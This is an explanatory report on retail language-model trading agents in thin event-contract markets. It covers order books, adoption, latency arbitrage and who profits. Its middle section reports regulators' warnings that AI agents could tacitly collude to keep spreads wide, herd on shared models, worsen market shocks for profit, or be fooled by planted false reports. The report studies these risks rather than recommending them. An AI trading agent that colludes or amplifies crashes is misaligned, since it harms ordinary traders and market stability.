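# Risks from autonomous language-model trading agents in thin retail markets

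## How thin markets and AI trading agents work

An AI trading agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads information, chooses trades and sends orders to a market. Banks and specialist firms have run automated traders for decades. Most private investors had nothing comparable until 2026, when several American brokerages began letting ordinary customers give an agent its own account and budget. Event contracts, which let people trade on the outcomes of elections, football games and interest-rate decisions, became a mass-market product at about the same time.

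Many of the markets open to small traders are thin, meaning they have few standing orders near the current price, so a modest order moves the price a lot. A clumsy order that would have no visible effect on the price of Apple shares can shift an obscure event contract by ten cents on the dollar, and the people trading there are often other amateurs. When the brokerage Robinhood announced agents for all its customers in September 2026, Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, asked what would happen if agents conferred and moved together into or out of an asset. How much damage they could do depends on how a thin market sets its price and on what an agent does when it trades.

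### The order book

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell at each price. The best bid is the highest price anyone is offering to pay, and the best offer is the lowest price anyone will accept. The spread is the gap between them, and the midpoint is halfway between them. Depth is the quantity available at and near the best prices. A maker posts a standing order and waits, while a taker accepts a standing order at once and gives up part of the spread in exchange for speed.

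An event contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Ignoring fees and the wait for payout, someone who thinks the event has a 60% chance should pay up to 60¢, which is why people read the price as a probability. Each contract has two sides, Yes and No, which together always pay $1, so bidding 48¢ for Yes amounts to offering to sell No at 52¢.

Now imagine a contract with a best bid of 48¢ and three standing offers to sell. The midpoint is 50¢.

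| Offer price | Contracts on offer | Running total | Cost of buying everything so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52¢ | 100 | 100 | $52.00 |
| 55¢ | 150 | 250 | $134.50 |
| 61¢ | 250 | 500 | $287.00 |

A trader who sends a market order (an instruction to buy immediately at whatever price is available) for 500 contracts takes all three offers and pays $287, or 57.4¢ a contract. That is $37 more than the contracts would cost at the midpoint, and the last 250 contracts account for $27.50 of the difference. The event must be at least 57.4% likely for the trader to break even on average.

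The order also changes the price everybody else sees. Because the latest trade took place at 61¢, an app that displays the last price now shows a 61% chance, up from about 50% a moment earlier, although nothing has happened in the world to change the odds. New sellers will probably bring the price back down, but in a quiet market that can take a while. If the buyer has second thoughts and sells straight away, the best bid is still 48¢. Even if that bid is large enough to absorb all 500 contracts, the sale brings in $240, which is $47 less than the buyer paid.

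A limit order avoids most of this by setting the worst price the trader will accept. With a limit of 55¢, the same order buys 250 contracts for $134.50, and the unfilled half stays in the book as a bid at 55¢, so the trader becomes a maker.

### Why most event markets are thin

An order book is thin when market makers don't find it worthwhile to post many orders, and their main worry is trading with someone who knows more than they do. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) traces the standard account to a 1985 model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom, in which the bid-ask spread compensates market makers for losses to better-informed traders.

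Suppose an event is 50% likely, 4% of the people trading already know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. Out of 1,000 traders, about 500 will on average want to buy, of whom 480 are guessing and 20 know the outcome. A maker selling at 52¢ earns an average of 2¢ from each of the 480, or $9.60 in total, and loses 48¢ to each of the 20, which is also $9.60. So 52¢ is the break-even offer, and by the same reasoning 48¢ is the break-even bid. If 20% of traders know the outcome, the break-even offer rises to 60¢ and the break-even bid falls to 40¢.

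Market makers in obscure contracts are more likely to trade against someone better informed. A presidential election attracts many traders with opinions but no private knowledge, while a contract on a county race or a minor company's shipments attracts few of them, so anyone who trades it is more likely to know something. Public news can also hurt makers by making their standing orders out of date. If a report lifts the true chance in the example to 70%, the first trader to arrive can buy all 500 contracts for $287 when they are worth $350, and the makers lose $63.

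The rewards are small. A market maker who earns 2¢ a contract in a market that trades 300 contracts a day makes $6, and still has to estimate a fair price and follow the news.

Adding another contract costs a venue little, however, so venues add them by the thousand. Axios' *Robinhood bets on the future of retail investing* (2025) described plans for thousands of new live events across politics, economics, culture and sports. Trading is not spread evenly across these contracts. Writing for the Pew Research Center, Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, put trading on that year's elections at $2.7 billion, compared with $8.5 billion for 2024 and roughly $3 billion already for 2028, two years ahead. The midterms had hundreds of separate races, while 2028 so far offers mainly the presidency, which suggests that a few famous contests attract most of the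 trading.

Parlays divide the market further. A parlay, which some venues call a combination or combo, pays only if several outcomes all happen. Twenty games with two possible results each allow 9,120 different three-game parlays, few of which could support a deep order book.

Competition between exchanges also splits the depth, because several can list a contract on the same event and each keeps its own order book. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that Robinhood's finance chief, Shiv Verma, told analysts in October that event contracts lack the routing that stocks and options have, so each product trades on the exchange that lists it. It also reports that Robinhood plans to move the vast majority of its event trading to two exchanges it partly owns, Rothera and Crypto.com, by early 2027. A customer's order on either of them can't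 reach a better offer on Kalshi.

### How much trades, and how little that tells about depth

Kalshi, a US exchange for event contracts, is the largest venue. Gouker put its volume for the third quarter of 2026 at about $142 billion, of which about $68 billion involved parlays. Its best-known rival, Polymarket, runs an international venue and a newer US one. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026) reports that Kalshi had 80.5% of the $19.46 billion traded in one week of late September. In DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume Nears $20B as Polymarket US Takes Bigger Share* (2026), the same total covers Kalshi and both Polymarket venues, so Polymarket's volume was about $3.8 billion.

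Trading rose further in October. Polymarket's US venue alone traded about $14.77 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026). Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) reports an estimate of $123.6 billion for all prediction markets, up 58% from September. The estimate comes from a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in the industry. Basis Desk's articles are AI-generated under a human editor, so the figure is worth checking. It implies about $78 billion for September, which is reasonably close to the roughly $83 billion that the $19.46 billion week would give over thirty days.

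These sums are much larger than the money people put at risk. Gouker gave Robinhood's third-quarter volume as $16.4 billion, and EconoTimes' *Robinhood Event Contracts Reach 16.4 Billion as Crypto Volume Falls* (2026) gave it as 16.4 billion contracts. The figures match because the industry counts every contract as $1, whatever its price. The 500-contract order above would count as $500 although the buyer paid $287, and a long-shot parlay bought for 3¢ would count as $1. Growth rates are safer to use. Roberts (2026) reported that Robinhood's customers traded 9 billion contracts in the first quarter of 2026 and 13 billion in the second, a rise of about 44%.

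These totals count trades and don't measure depth. A contract can trade heavily during a match while its book holds only a few hundred contracts at any moment. Kalshi and Polymarket let anyone inspect the live book for a single contract. A lack of depth can easily cost a small trader more than broker fees. Robinhood's revenue from event contracts was $173 million in the third quarter, or about one cent a contract. In the invented book, the shortage of sellers cost the buyer 7.4¢ a contract.

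### Three kinds of automated trader

A bot is any automated trader, whether or not it uses a language model. The oldest kind follows a programmer's rules at high speed. Aldridge recounts that by the late 2000s, high-speed trading firms had taken over market making on most electronic venues, posting standing orders and earning the spread. Speed is just as useful to takers. When public news changes an asset's value, the first program to reach the exchange can trade against outdated orders before makers withdraw them. On the London Stock Exchange, these races last microseconds. Rule-based bots react to numbers in a data feed, such as a score or a price on another venue, rather than interpreting news stories. A rule might be "if the home side scores, buy every offer below 70¢".

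At the New York brokerage Public, by contrast, a language model writes the trading rules but takes no part in the trading. Public began offering this in March 2026 and extended it to Kalshi's event contracts in September. In *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, Grigera Naón (2026) described how the customer explains a strategy in ordinary language, the software turns it into a visual plan with fixed conditions, and the customer reviews and approves the plan. The plan then runs as fixed code and can't trade outside those conditions. It can buy and sell event contracts, or use their prices as a signal for the rest of a portfolio. For example, a plan might sell some shares when the odds of a rate cut fall below a chosen level.

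The brokerage Public calls these programs agents, but once the customer has approved the plan they behave like the older rule-following bots. If the model misunderstood the request, the mistake is in the plan, where a careful customer can catch it before any money moves. If the plan is sound but circumstances later change, the program will still act when its condition is met.

Robinhood lets language models make trading decisions. In May 2026 it opened its platform to outside agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an authorised model use outside data and services. A customer with an agent already running on a model such as Anthropic's Claude could connect it to a dedicated Robinhood account and let it pursue a strategy there without a person approving each trade. *Robinhood launches agentic trading, announces credit card for AI agents* (Roberts, 2026) reported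 that the company was aiming at tech-savvy early adopters who would bring their own tools. In September Robinhood announced a version for everyone else, built into its app. Customers name an agent, choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and give it instructions in plain English.

Software of this type is a language-model agent in the strict sense, because a model reads, decides and places orders without a person approving each one. Some of Robinhood's in-app agents don't meet this definition, because per-trade approval is on by default, though customers can switch it off at any time (Robinhood, 2026). The number of autonomous traders the company has created will depend largely on how many customers do so. Robinhood also announced Loops, standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, such as checking the market every morning or running a strategy overnight. Loops closely resemble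 Public's plans, but if the model makes a new decision each time, as Robinhood's description implies, it could make different trades on two identical mornings.

### One decision, from headline to order

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies and divides a trading agent's work into perception, memory, reasoning and execution, with the result of each trade feeding back into the next decision. In an invented example, a customer connects an agent directly to an event-contract venue and tells it to trade on drug approvals, spending up to $300 at a time. One contract pays $1 if a regulator approves a certain drug by the end of December. The table shows its order book.

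A language model does nothing between requests, so an ordinary program has to call it, on a timer or when an alert comes in. The program sends the model the customer's instruction and a list of tools, which are commands such as "search the news", "get a price" or "place an order". When the model's text reply contains a request for a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model places an order or stops.

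The model first requests news and receives a story saying that an advisory panel has backed the drug. It then requests the price and receives a bid of 48¢ and an offer of 52¢. If the price tool is designed to return only the best prices, the model can't tell from its input that only 100 contracts are available at 52¢.

The program then adds whatever the agent has stored in memory. Xia and colleagues distinguish working memory (the text in the current input) from databases the agent searches for similar past situations and from organised stores of facts. Here the stored information is the account balance, a note that the agent holds no position in this drug, and perhaps a remark from an earlier trade that panel votes tend to be good news.

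Next the model writes out its reasoning. Panel support usually precedes approval, so it estimates a 60% chance of approval. At the offer price of 52¢, the expected profit looks like 8¢ a contract. Five hundred contracts would cost $260, within the customer's limit, for an expected profit of $40. The model decides to buy.

To place an order, the model enters the contract, side, quantity and order type in the order tool. The program sends the request to the venue, which confirms that the account holds enough money before the order reaches the book. If the model chose a market order, the customer pays $287. If the true chance is 60%, as the model estimates, the contracts are worth $300, so the expected profit is $13 instead of $40, and the last 250 contracts, bought at 61¢ each, lose money on average. A limit order at 55¢ would have bought half as many contracts for an expected profit of $15.50,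 with less than half the money at stake. If the true chance is 57%, the market order has an expected loss of $2.

Researchers haven't always caught this kind of mistake. Xia and colleagues looked most closely at 80 studies that tested a system's trades in a backtest, a simulation or a live market, and 47 of them reported explicit trading costs.

The fill report goes into memory and the cycle ends. In the next cycle, the agent may check the price again and see a last trade of 61¢, which was its own. Unless the program records this clearly, the model could treat the jump as a sign that other people have reached the same view.

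The whole sequence takes at least seconds, and often much longer if the model reads several documents, so the agent cannot react before a bot that responds in microseconds. Its advantage, if it has one, is that it can interpret a panel report or court ruling that a simple rule-based program could not, and can do so at any hour for thousands of contracts that no professional follows.

### How many people use them

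Use of Robinhood's agents has grown quickly from a small base. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July 2026, or about one for every 400 of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers. By late September, according to Robinhood, more than 150,000 customers had opened one, or about one in 190 of the roughly 29 million customers Roberts cited.

Agent accounts hold a small share of the money at Robinhood. In 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's October 27 earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev tells investors that these accounts held more than $250 million. That was about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion held at Robinhood or, spread over 150,000 customers, about $1,700 each. Tenev said that every agent account starts empty, so customers had chosen to move all of this money in, and that use and trading were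 both accelerating. In July, Abhishek Fatehpuria, Robinhood's vice president of product management, told The Information that customers were mostly experimenting. Some appeared to use agents mainly for research, and others set several against one another to see which did best.

Robinhood's figure for September is that agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day, and looking up a price counts as using a tool. Roberts wrote that agents were transacting that often, but across 150,000 accounts the figure comes to about 200 requests per account per day. That is plausible for software that keeps checking quotes and far too many to be mostly trades.

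Robinhood is also not the only way in. Roberts listed eToro, Public and Coinbase among the firms that let customers connect their own agents.

As far as the public record shows, Robinhood's agents can't yet trade event contracts, the capability that matters most for thin markets. At the May launch the agents could trade only stocks, and Quartz reported that the company intended to add options, crypto, event contracts and futures. By July the agents could trade options and crypto was due soon, but The Information wrote only that event contracts could follow. In October Tenev was still talking about adding asset classes, and his opening remarks didn't mention event contracts for agents.

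That barrier is lower than it looks, because Public's approved plans already trade Kalshi contracts, and both Kalshi and Polymarket accept orders from customers' own software. Anyone with modest technical skill can therefore connect a language-model agent without a brokerage's help. Agents at Robinhood can also find thin order books without trading event contracts. Options on a single company come in dozens or hundreds of versions, many of which hardly trade, and there are far fewer standing orders for shares overnight than during the day. Robinhood already lets customers trade hundreds of stocks and funds overnight on weekdays, and it plans to add weekends early in 2027 if regulators agree.

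## Three views of what AI agents will do to small traders

Well-informed observers disagree about whether the people already trading in thin markets would gain or lose if agents arrived in large numbers. Several central bankers have warned of a new hazard. Brokerages sell agents as a help to ordinary customers, and some standard economics supports this view. Other economists think the danger is old, and that speed and the exchange's rules determine who loses while the language model matters little. The views can overlap. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example, warns about agents in a crisis but credits AI with improving markets on ordinary days.

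### The case that agents are a new hazard

1. Agents run on a handful of models and read much the same news and prices, so many of them will make the same trade at the same time.
2. Agents that pursue profit can arrive at collusion or manipulation without any instruction to do so.
3. Thin markets have few other orders to absorb the resulting trades, and their safeguards may be weaker.

So agents can hurt the people trading alongside them even when every agent does what its owner asked.

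Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a short version of this argument to a central bankers' forum in June, in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She was concerned that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify price swings in a stressed market, especially if their objectives drift from the ones people set. A month later, in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) predicted that future flash crashes (violent price moves that largely reverse within minutes) may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information. He also noted that financial firms depend on a small number of model, data and cloud providers. For example, customers who use Robinhood's in-app agents choose between models from two companies.

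Similarity among agents matters because averaging their estimates doesn't cancel the errors they share. Suppose 100 agents each estimate the fair price of an event contract, and each is typically wrong by 10¢ (one standard deviation). If their errors are unrelated, the average is typically wrong by only 1¢. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by 10¢ × √(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 7.1¢. Even with a million agents, the typical error would still be about 7.1¢.

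In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) model a market in which this kind of herding reinforces both people's growing dependence on AI and the effect of forecasts on the prices they are meant to predict. The second effect resembles the drug-approval example, where the agent could mistake its own purchase at 61¢ for news.

Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, has made the fullest case that agents could misbehave without being told to. Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, describes two hypothetical trading programs, "Val", which estimates what assets are worth, and "Flo", which predicts what other traders will do. Val's success creates a risk because investors move money to whichever design performs best until most of the market uses it. The market then loses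 the variety that protected it from any one mistake.

Flo's danger comes from competing against the same rivals day after day, because cooperation is often profitable in a repeated game. Take the invented contract from the previous section, on which a maker breaks even by offering at 52¢. Suppose it has only two makers, both agents, and buyers want 100 contracts a day. If both agents offer at 55¢ and share the customers, each earns 3¢ on 50 contracts, or $1.50 a day. An agent that cuts its offer to 54¢ sells all 100 and earns $2 that day. But if its rival responds by dropping to 52¢ and staying there, neither earns anything afterwards. The first agent would gain 50¢ once and lose $1.50 every day after that, so two agents that expect this response will both stay at 55¢. Every buyer then pays 3¢ too much, even though the agents never exchange a message. Economists call this tacit collusion.

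Hall went further, arguing that if Flo makes its best profits in turbulent markets, it has a reason to make a shock worse. The whole committee later expressed the same worry in a 2025 report, according to *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*, a news story archived on News Sniffer. Hall returned to the subject in November 2026. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported a warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of standing orders.

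Hall's two programs differ from the agents that brokerages now offer. Flo learns by reinforcement, so its profits and losses change the neural network itself. An agent on Robinhood runs on a general-purpose model, and a bad trade changes the agent's stored notes, not the model. Such an agent probably won't learn to collude by trial and error. It might still work out how to collude, since its training text includes plenty of game theory, or infer from its notes that cutting prices has never been profitable. The argument that agents will collude is therefore weaker for retail agents than for the programs Hall described, but the argument about similarity is, if anything, stronger.

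Adrian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, wrote that the speed of automated trading may spread from liquid markets to less liquid ones, where trading halts and kill switches (controls that stop a trader from sending orders) may work less well. He mainly meant private and off-exchange markets. An event contract trades on an exchange that can halt it, so his point applies most clearly when several exchanges list the same event and only one stops trading.

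These officials all say that they are forecasting. Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in critical financial functions limited, but added that trouble could arise even when each system works as intended. A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's markets regulator, found that 46% of the firms that answered in full had deployed agents able to act within set restrictions, while only 2% had given agents broad autonomy.

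Professional traders' caution about AI agents is little reassurance to small traders. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Robinhood customers can already let an agent trade without approving each trade. Autonomous trading could therefore become common among amateurs before it does among professionals, and the warnings deal mainly with professionals.

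### The case that agents help

1. Many markets are thin because following them costs more attention than it earns.
2. Agents make attention cheap, so somebody will find it worthwhile to post orders and correct prices in contracts that no professional watches.
3. Trading firms have had automated tools for decades, and agents give ordinary people something comparable.

So small traders should get narrower spreads, more accurate prices and a fairer contest.

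The previous section described a maker who earns $6 a day from a quiet contract. Suppose following the news on it takes fifteen minutes a day. For someone who values an hour at $30, that time costs $7.50, so the work isn't worth doing. If an agent can do the same job with twenty checks a day at 5¢ each, it costs $1 and leaves a profit of $5. Other people then have a reason to run agents that compete for that profit by offering better prices. At 300 contracts a day, a margin of a third of a cent per contract would cover the agent's costs, compared with the 2¢ the human maker was earning.

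Agents that take existing orders can also help if they know something. Hall explained this using Val, which buys what is cheap and sells what is expensive, pushing prices towards their true value. In the drug-approval example, the clumsy order moved the price to 61¢. If the drug's true chance of approval was 60%, that price gave anyone who looked at the contract afterwards a nearly correct forecast. If the true chance was still 50%, the order made the forecast worse.

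Some support for this view comes from people better known for their warnings. In the July article, Adrian credits AI-driven trading with improving liquidity, lowering trading costs and speeding up price discovery (the process by which prices absorb information) under normal conditions. Adrian adds that well-governed AI could reduce human biases and make decisions more diverse. Hall thought it quite possible that new AI models would at first make markets more varied and resilient, and only later less so.

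Brokerages such as Robinhood and Public, whose tools take instructions in plain English, also argue that agents improve access to the market. An agent can check prices every morning for a customer whose job and family leave no time for it. If its instructions are clear, it can also keep to a spending limit that a person might break out of boredom or to win back losses.

The earlier calculation counted the similarity of agents' estimates against them, but human traders copy one another too. Suppose human traders' estimates are typically wrong by 20¢, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The average of 100 such estimates is typically wrong by about 11¢, compared with 7.1¢ for the agents, whose estimates are more alike. If agents are accurate enough, a market full of them can be both more uniform and closer to the truth.

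This case is weakest on who benefits. Before fees, one trader's profit on an event contract is always another's loss, so small traders can't get richer as a group when their agents trade with one another. They have to win money from professionals or save money through spreads that narrow for everyone. Those savings depend on agents posting orders. If most agents instead take the best offer, as a customer who types "buy if the news is good" might expect, they use up depth that others supplied.

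### The case that the danger is an old one

1. Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so when public news breaks, the fastest trader gets the outdated orders.
2. The owner of an outdated order loses the same amount whether a person, a simple bot or a language model posted it.
3. Herding, manipulation and crashes all happened before language models existed.

So speed and market design decide who loses, and the remedy is to change the rules for everyone.

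Eric Budish, an economist at the University of Chicago, is the best-known critic of the races that this design creates. He would end them by matching orders in frequent auctions. Joshua Della Vedova's reading of prediction markets supports the same emphasis on speed and design. If a retail customer's agent had posted the outdated offers in the earlier example, the customer would have lost the $63. An agent that tried to buy on the same news would have arrived seconds later, after the cheap offers were gone. People who never enter a race also pay, because makers widen their spreads to cover these losses.

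Hall's experience is consistent with this view. He started trading in the mid-1990s, when banks and hedge funds were hiring mathematicians to pursue the same quantitative strategies. The most admired fund, Long-Term Capital Management, had Nobel laureates among its founders, and the Federal Reserve coordinated its rescue when it nearly collapsed in 1998. Hall also accepted that human traders already have an incentive to amplify shocks, and that market-abuse rules exist to restrain them.

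In Future Nexus' *All Insights*, a commentator who spent three decades pricing risk applies the point to Breeden's warning. The commentator writes that the market unwind of July 2026 "required no autonomous agent". People who had read the same essay bought the same shares with borrowed money, and because they had borrowed, their shared opinion led to forced selling.

This is good evidence that herding can happen without AI, but it is less informative about whether AI makes herding more likely, since a brokerage can now give thousands of customers agents that read the same essay on the same morning. The argument about races is also limited, because a language model may be the fastest trader on news that has to be read, such as a court ruling, in which case it does affect who loses.

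### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions, and the table gives the findings that would favour each view.

| Question | A new hazard | A help | An old danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses now? | Losses rise as agents arrive, even in contracts where speed hardly matters | Small traders' costs fall in contracts where agents are active | Slow traders lose to fast ones, with or without agents |
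| Do agents trade well? | Agents make the same mistakes at the same time | Agents' estimates beat the market price after costs | Agents lose to faster bots much as people do |
| Do agents collude? | Agents hold spreads above the competitive level without instruction | Agents undercut one another until spreads barely cover costs | Simple bots hold spreads up just as well |
| Do agents crash markets? | Prices fall further when most agents share a model | Agents buy during a fall and prices recover sooner | Falls depend on depth and leverage, whoever is trading |
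| Do agents manipulate, or get fooled? | Agents push prices around unprompted, or one false story moves many at once | Agents recognise false stories and trade against manipulators | The same tricks work equally well on people and simple bots |

Somebody loses on every event contract, so losses alone can't show how agents affect who loses. Finding out whether the same kinds of people lose more after agents arrive, and to whom, requires records that distinguish agents from people and fast traders from slow ones.

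Trading well means more than making money, since agents with no skill could profit in a month when most of their bets happened to pay off. To support the view that agents help, their estimates have to be more accurate than the prices they paid, across many unrelated events, and by enough to cover the spread and the cost of running the model.

Market makers in obscure contracts need wider spreads to cover their losses to better-informed traders, so a wide spread there may not be a sign of collusion. Evidence of collusion would have to show that agents earn more than they need to cover those losses, and preferably that they punish a rival that cuts its price.

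For crashes, the useful comparison is between agents that share a model, agents that run on different models, and people, all with the same money and news. Breeden said that the Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find which features of an agent's design cause herding. If swapping the models changes the size of a crash, that supports the officials who see a new hazard, but if only changes to market depth or the exchange's rules do so, that supports Budish's side.

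An agent can also do harm when neither it nor its owner intends to manipulate the market. A single, easily planted false report may be enough to make hundreds of similar agents buy, and whoever planted it can then sell to them. This harm is to be expected both on the officials' view, which is that agents are dangerous because they behave alike, and on the view based on past market manipulation. A test that distinguishes the two views would have to measure whether such a report fools many agents at once more easily than it fools a crowd of people.

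## Who loses to fast automated traders

Slower traders lose money to faster ones most directly through latency arbitrage, in which a fast trader profits by filling an outdated standing order before its owner can change it. Suppose a customer thinks an event is 40% likely and leaves a standing order to sell 50 contracts at 40¢ each. A court then publishes a ruling that raises the chance to 70%. The first trader to accept the offer pays $20 for contracts that are now worth $35, gaining $15 at the customer's expense.

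The ruling was public, and the customer would have withdrawn the offer after reading it. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) defines latency arbitrage as making money from information that many traders see at the same moment, whereas the Glosten-Milgrom model described earlier concerns information that only some traders have. Somebody collects the $15 even if every trader is equally fast, because the exchange handles messages one at a time. If the seller's software reacts exactly as quickly as nine bots trying to buy, it withdraws the offer in time once in ten attempts on average. A person who has to read the news and tap a screen will almost never withdraw the offer in time.

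Two other kinds of loss can look the same on an account statement. If the customer buys 50 contracts at 52¢ when the fair price is 50¢, the $1 difference pays a market maker for being ready to trade. If someone who has studied the court filings for a week buys the customer's 50 contracts at 40¢ the day before the ruling, the customer again loses $15, but the buyer risked being wrong. A one-minute delay on every purchase would have saved the customer from the bots that raced to trade on the ruling, but it would have made no difference to the other two trades.

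### What races cost in the stock market

Most races don't show up in ordinary market data, which record the trader who got the order but not those who arrived too late. Aquilina and O'Neill worked for Britain's markets regulator, which could require the London Stock Exchange to hand over every message, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. The sample covers the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, contains 2.2 billion messages. The researchers counted it as a race when several firms went for the same standing order at nearly the same instant and some failed.

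Aquilina and colleagues counted 537 races a day, about one a minute, in the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest London-listed companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, but the average race was worth about £2, and in one race in five the winner was losing money a second later.

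Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the taking in races but supplied only 42% of the standing orders that other traders took, so money flowed on balance from the rest of the market to the fastest firms. The rest of the market includes banks, funds and slower trading firms, so these figures don't show small investors' losses separately.

Small investors pay for these races mainly through wider spreads. Aquilina and colleagues put this cost at about 0.005% of the value traded, or about 50p on a £10,000 purchase, out of a total spread cost of a little over £3. They estimated that removing the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, and that the sums at stake across the world's stock markets come to about $5 billion a year.

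A person buying shares in a large company would hardly notice losing 50p. But an event contract can jump by 30¢ on one piece of news, and a customer who has offered to sell at 40¢ then loses $15, half of the $30 at risk. In an obscure contract, $15 may be too little to attract a fast firm. Opportunities vary widely even among shares. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) reports an average of 68 latency-arbitrage opportunities per stock per day, with a standard deviation of 169 and a maximum of 1,211, which suggests that a minority of busy stocks and days supplies most of them.

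Fast traders can also profit by spotting a large order in progress. A pension fund that wants a million shares usually buys them in small pieces to avoid pushing up the price, and a program that recognises the pattern can buy shares before the fund finishes and sell them to it for more. *Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?* (Hirschey, 2021) found that high-frequency firms on Nasdaq tended to buy and sell just ahead of other investors, and that faster reactions to news did not explain it. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (Van Kervel and Menkveld, 2019) found that fast firms at first took the other side of large orders, which helps the institution, but later traded in the same direction when the institution was especially well informed.

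These studies concern institutions trying to hide large orders. In a thin market for an event contract, 500 contracts is a large order, and a customer who splits it into five purchases of 100 leaves a similar pattern of trades.

Automation has also saved investors money. Until 2003, specialists on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange updated the best bid and offer by hand. The exchange then automated the job over several months, giving algorithms faster information in some stocks before others. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008) used this staggered schedule as a natural experiment. They found that spreads narrowed in the largest companies, mainly because market makers lost less to better-informed traders.

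The result fits the view that agents will help small traders, with two qualifications. Hendershott and colleagues found no significant effect for smaller companies, where their test was weaker, so there is least evidence about the markets most like obscure event contracts. They also found that makers' revenue per trade rose, so makers kept some of the savings. They attributed the rise to limited competition among the few firms that had good algorithms at first.

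### Who wins and loses on event contracts

Polymarket keeps a public ledger of completed trades, so researchers can add up each account's gains and losses. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* (Silverman, Popper and Patino, April 2026) reports Bloomberg's analysis of the roughly two million accounts active since the start of 2025. Almost half had made or lost less than $10. More than 100,000 had lost at least $1,000, nearly twice as many as had gained that much.

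The reporters sorted accounts with a definition from Joshua Della Vedova, a finance professor at the University of San Diego. It counts an account as a bot if it averages at least 50 trades on the days it trades, or makes at least 1,000 trades in the whole sample. By this measure, bots gained $131 million and everyone else necessarily lost the same amount. Most of the profit went to 823 accounts that made more than $100,000 each, for a total of at least $82 million.

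Della Vedova studied 222 million trades and found that retail traders lost money while bots made $133 million, even though retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and bots 49.9%. Better forecasting doesn't seem to explain the gap, but profit also depends on the price paid. A trader who buys at 85¢ and is right 80% of the time loses 5¢ a contract on average, while one who buys at 45¢ and is right half the time gains 5¢.

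Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, a summary of Della Vedova's paper, reports that bots entered more than eight days before a contract settled, on average, compared with about three days for casual traders. This difference in timing accounted for roughly 70% of the bots' advantage, and most of the rest came from earning the spread and placing orders more carefully. The timing advantage has little to do with microsecond speed. A patient person could in principle enter on the same day as a bot, though following hundreds of contracts to find the right day would be hard without software.

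Della Vedova's result concerns averages, so a small number of traders may still be good forecasters. In *If You Bet on Polymarket*, Wilkins reported on a study from London Business School and Yale that classed 3.14% of accounts as skilled and found that they took more than 30% of the profits. A group that small could easily go unnoticed in an average over millions of accounts.

In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analysed 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion and sorted traders by the type of order they used. Charles Martineau, one of the four co-authors, told Bloomberg that around 69% of traders had lost money since 2022. Among the accounts in profit, the top 1% took 76.5% of the gains. The successful accounts mostly posted limit orders and waited, while the unsuccessful ones mostly accepted offers immediately. Edelstein (2026) reported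 for the gambling news site InGame that an earlier draft had 70.8% of users losing money and the top 1% taking 84% of the gains, so the exact shares are less certain than the pattern.

This pattern is hard to reconcile with latency arbitrage being the main cause of people's losses. In the 40¢ example, the taker wins and the maker loses. If such races decided who makes money on event contracts, takers as a group should profit, but on Polymarket makers earn most of the profits.

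Makers win on Kalshi too. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) covers more than 400 million trades between July 2021 and mid-May 2026, with total volume above $32 billion. The institute, a progressive think tank, estimated that takers lost $583.5 million, about 1.8% of volume. Sports accounted for $371.6 million of the loss.

The institute treats every taker as an ordinary customer, which is only roughly accurate. Professional bots also take orders, and if they profit, their gains offset part of ordinary takers' losses in the total. Some makers are ordinary customers who set a limit price and waited. The $583.5 million therefore measures what takers lost to makers, and small traders could have lost more or less than that.

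### Why takers lose without a race

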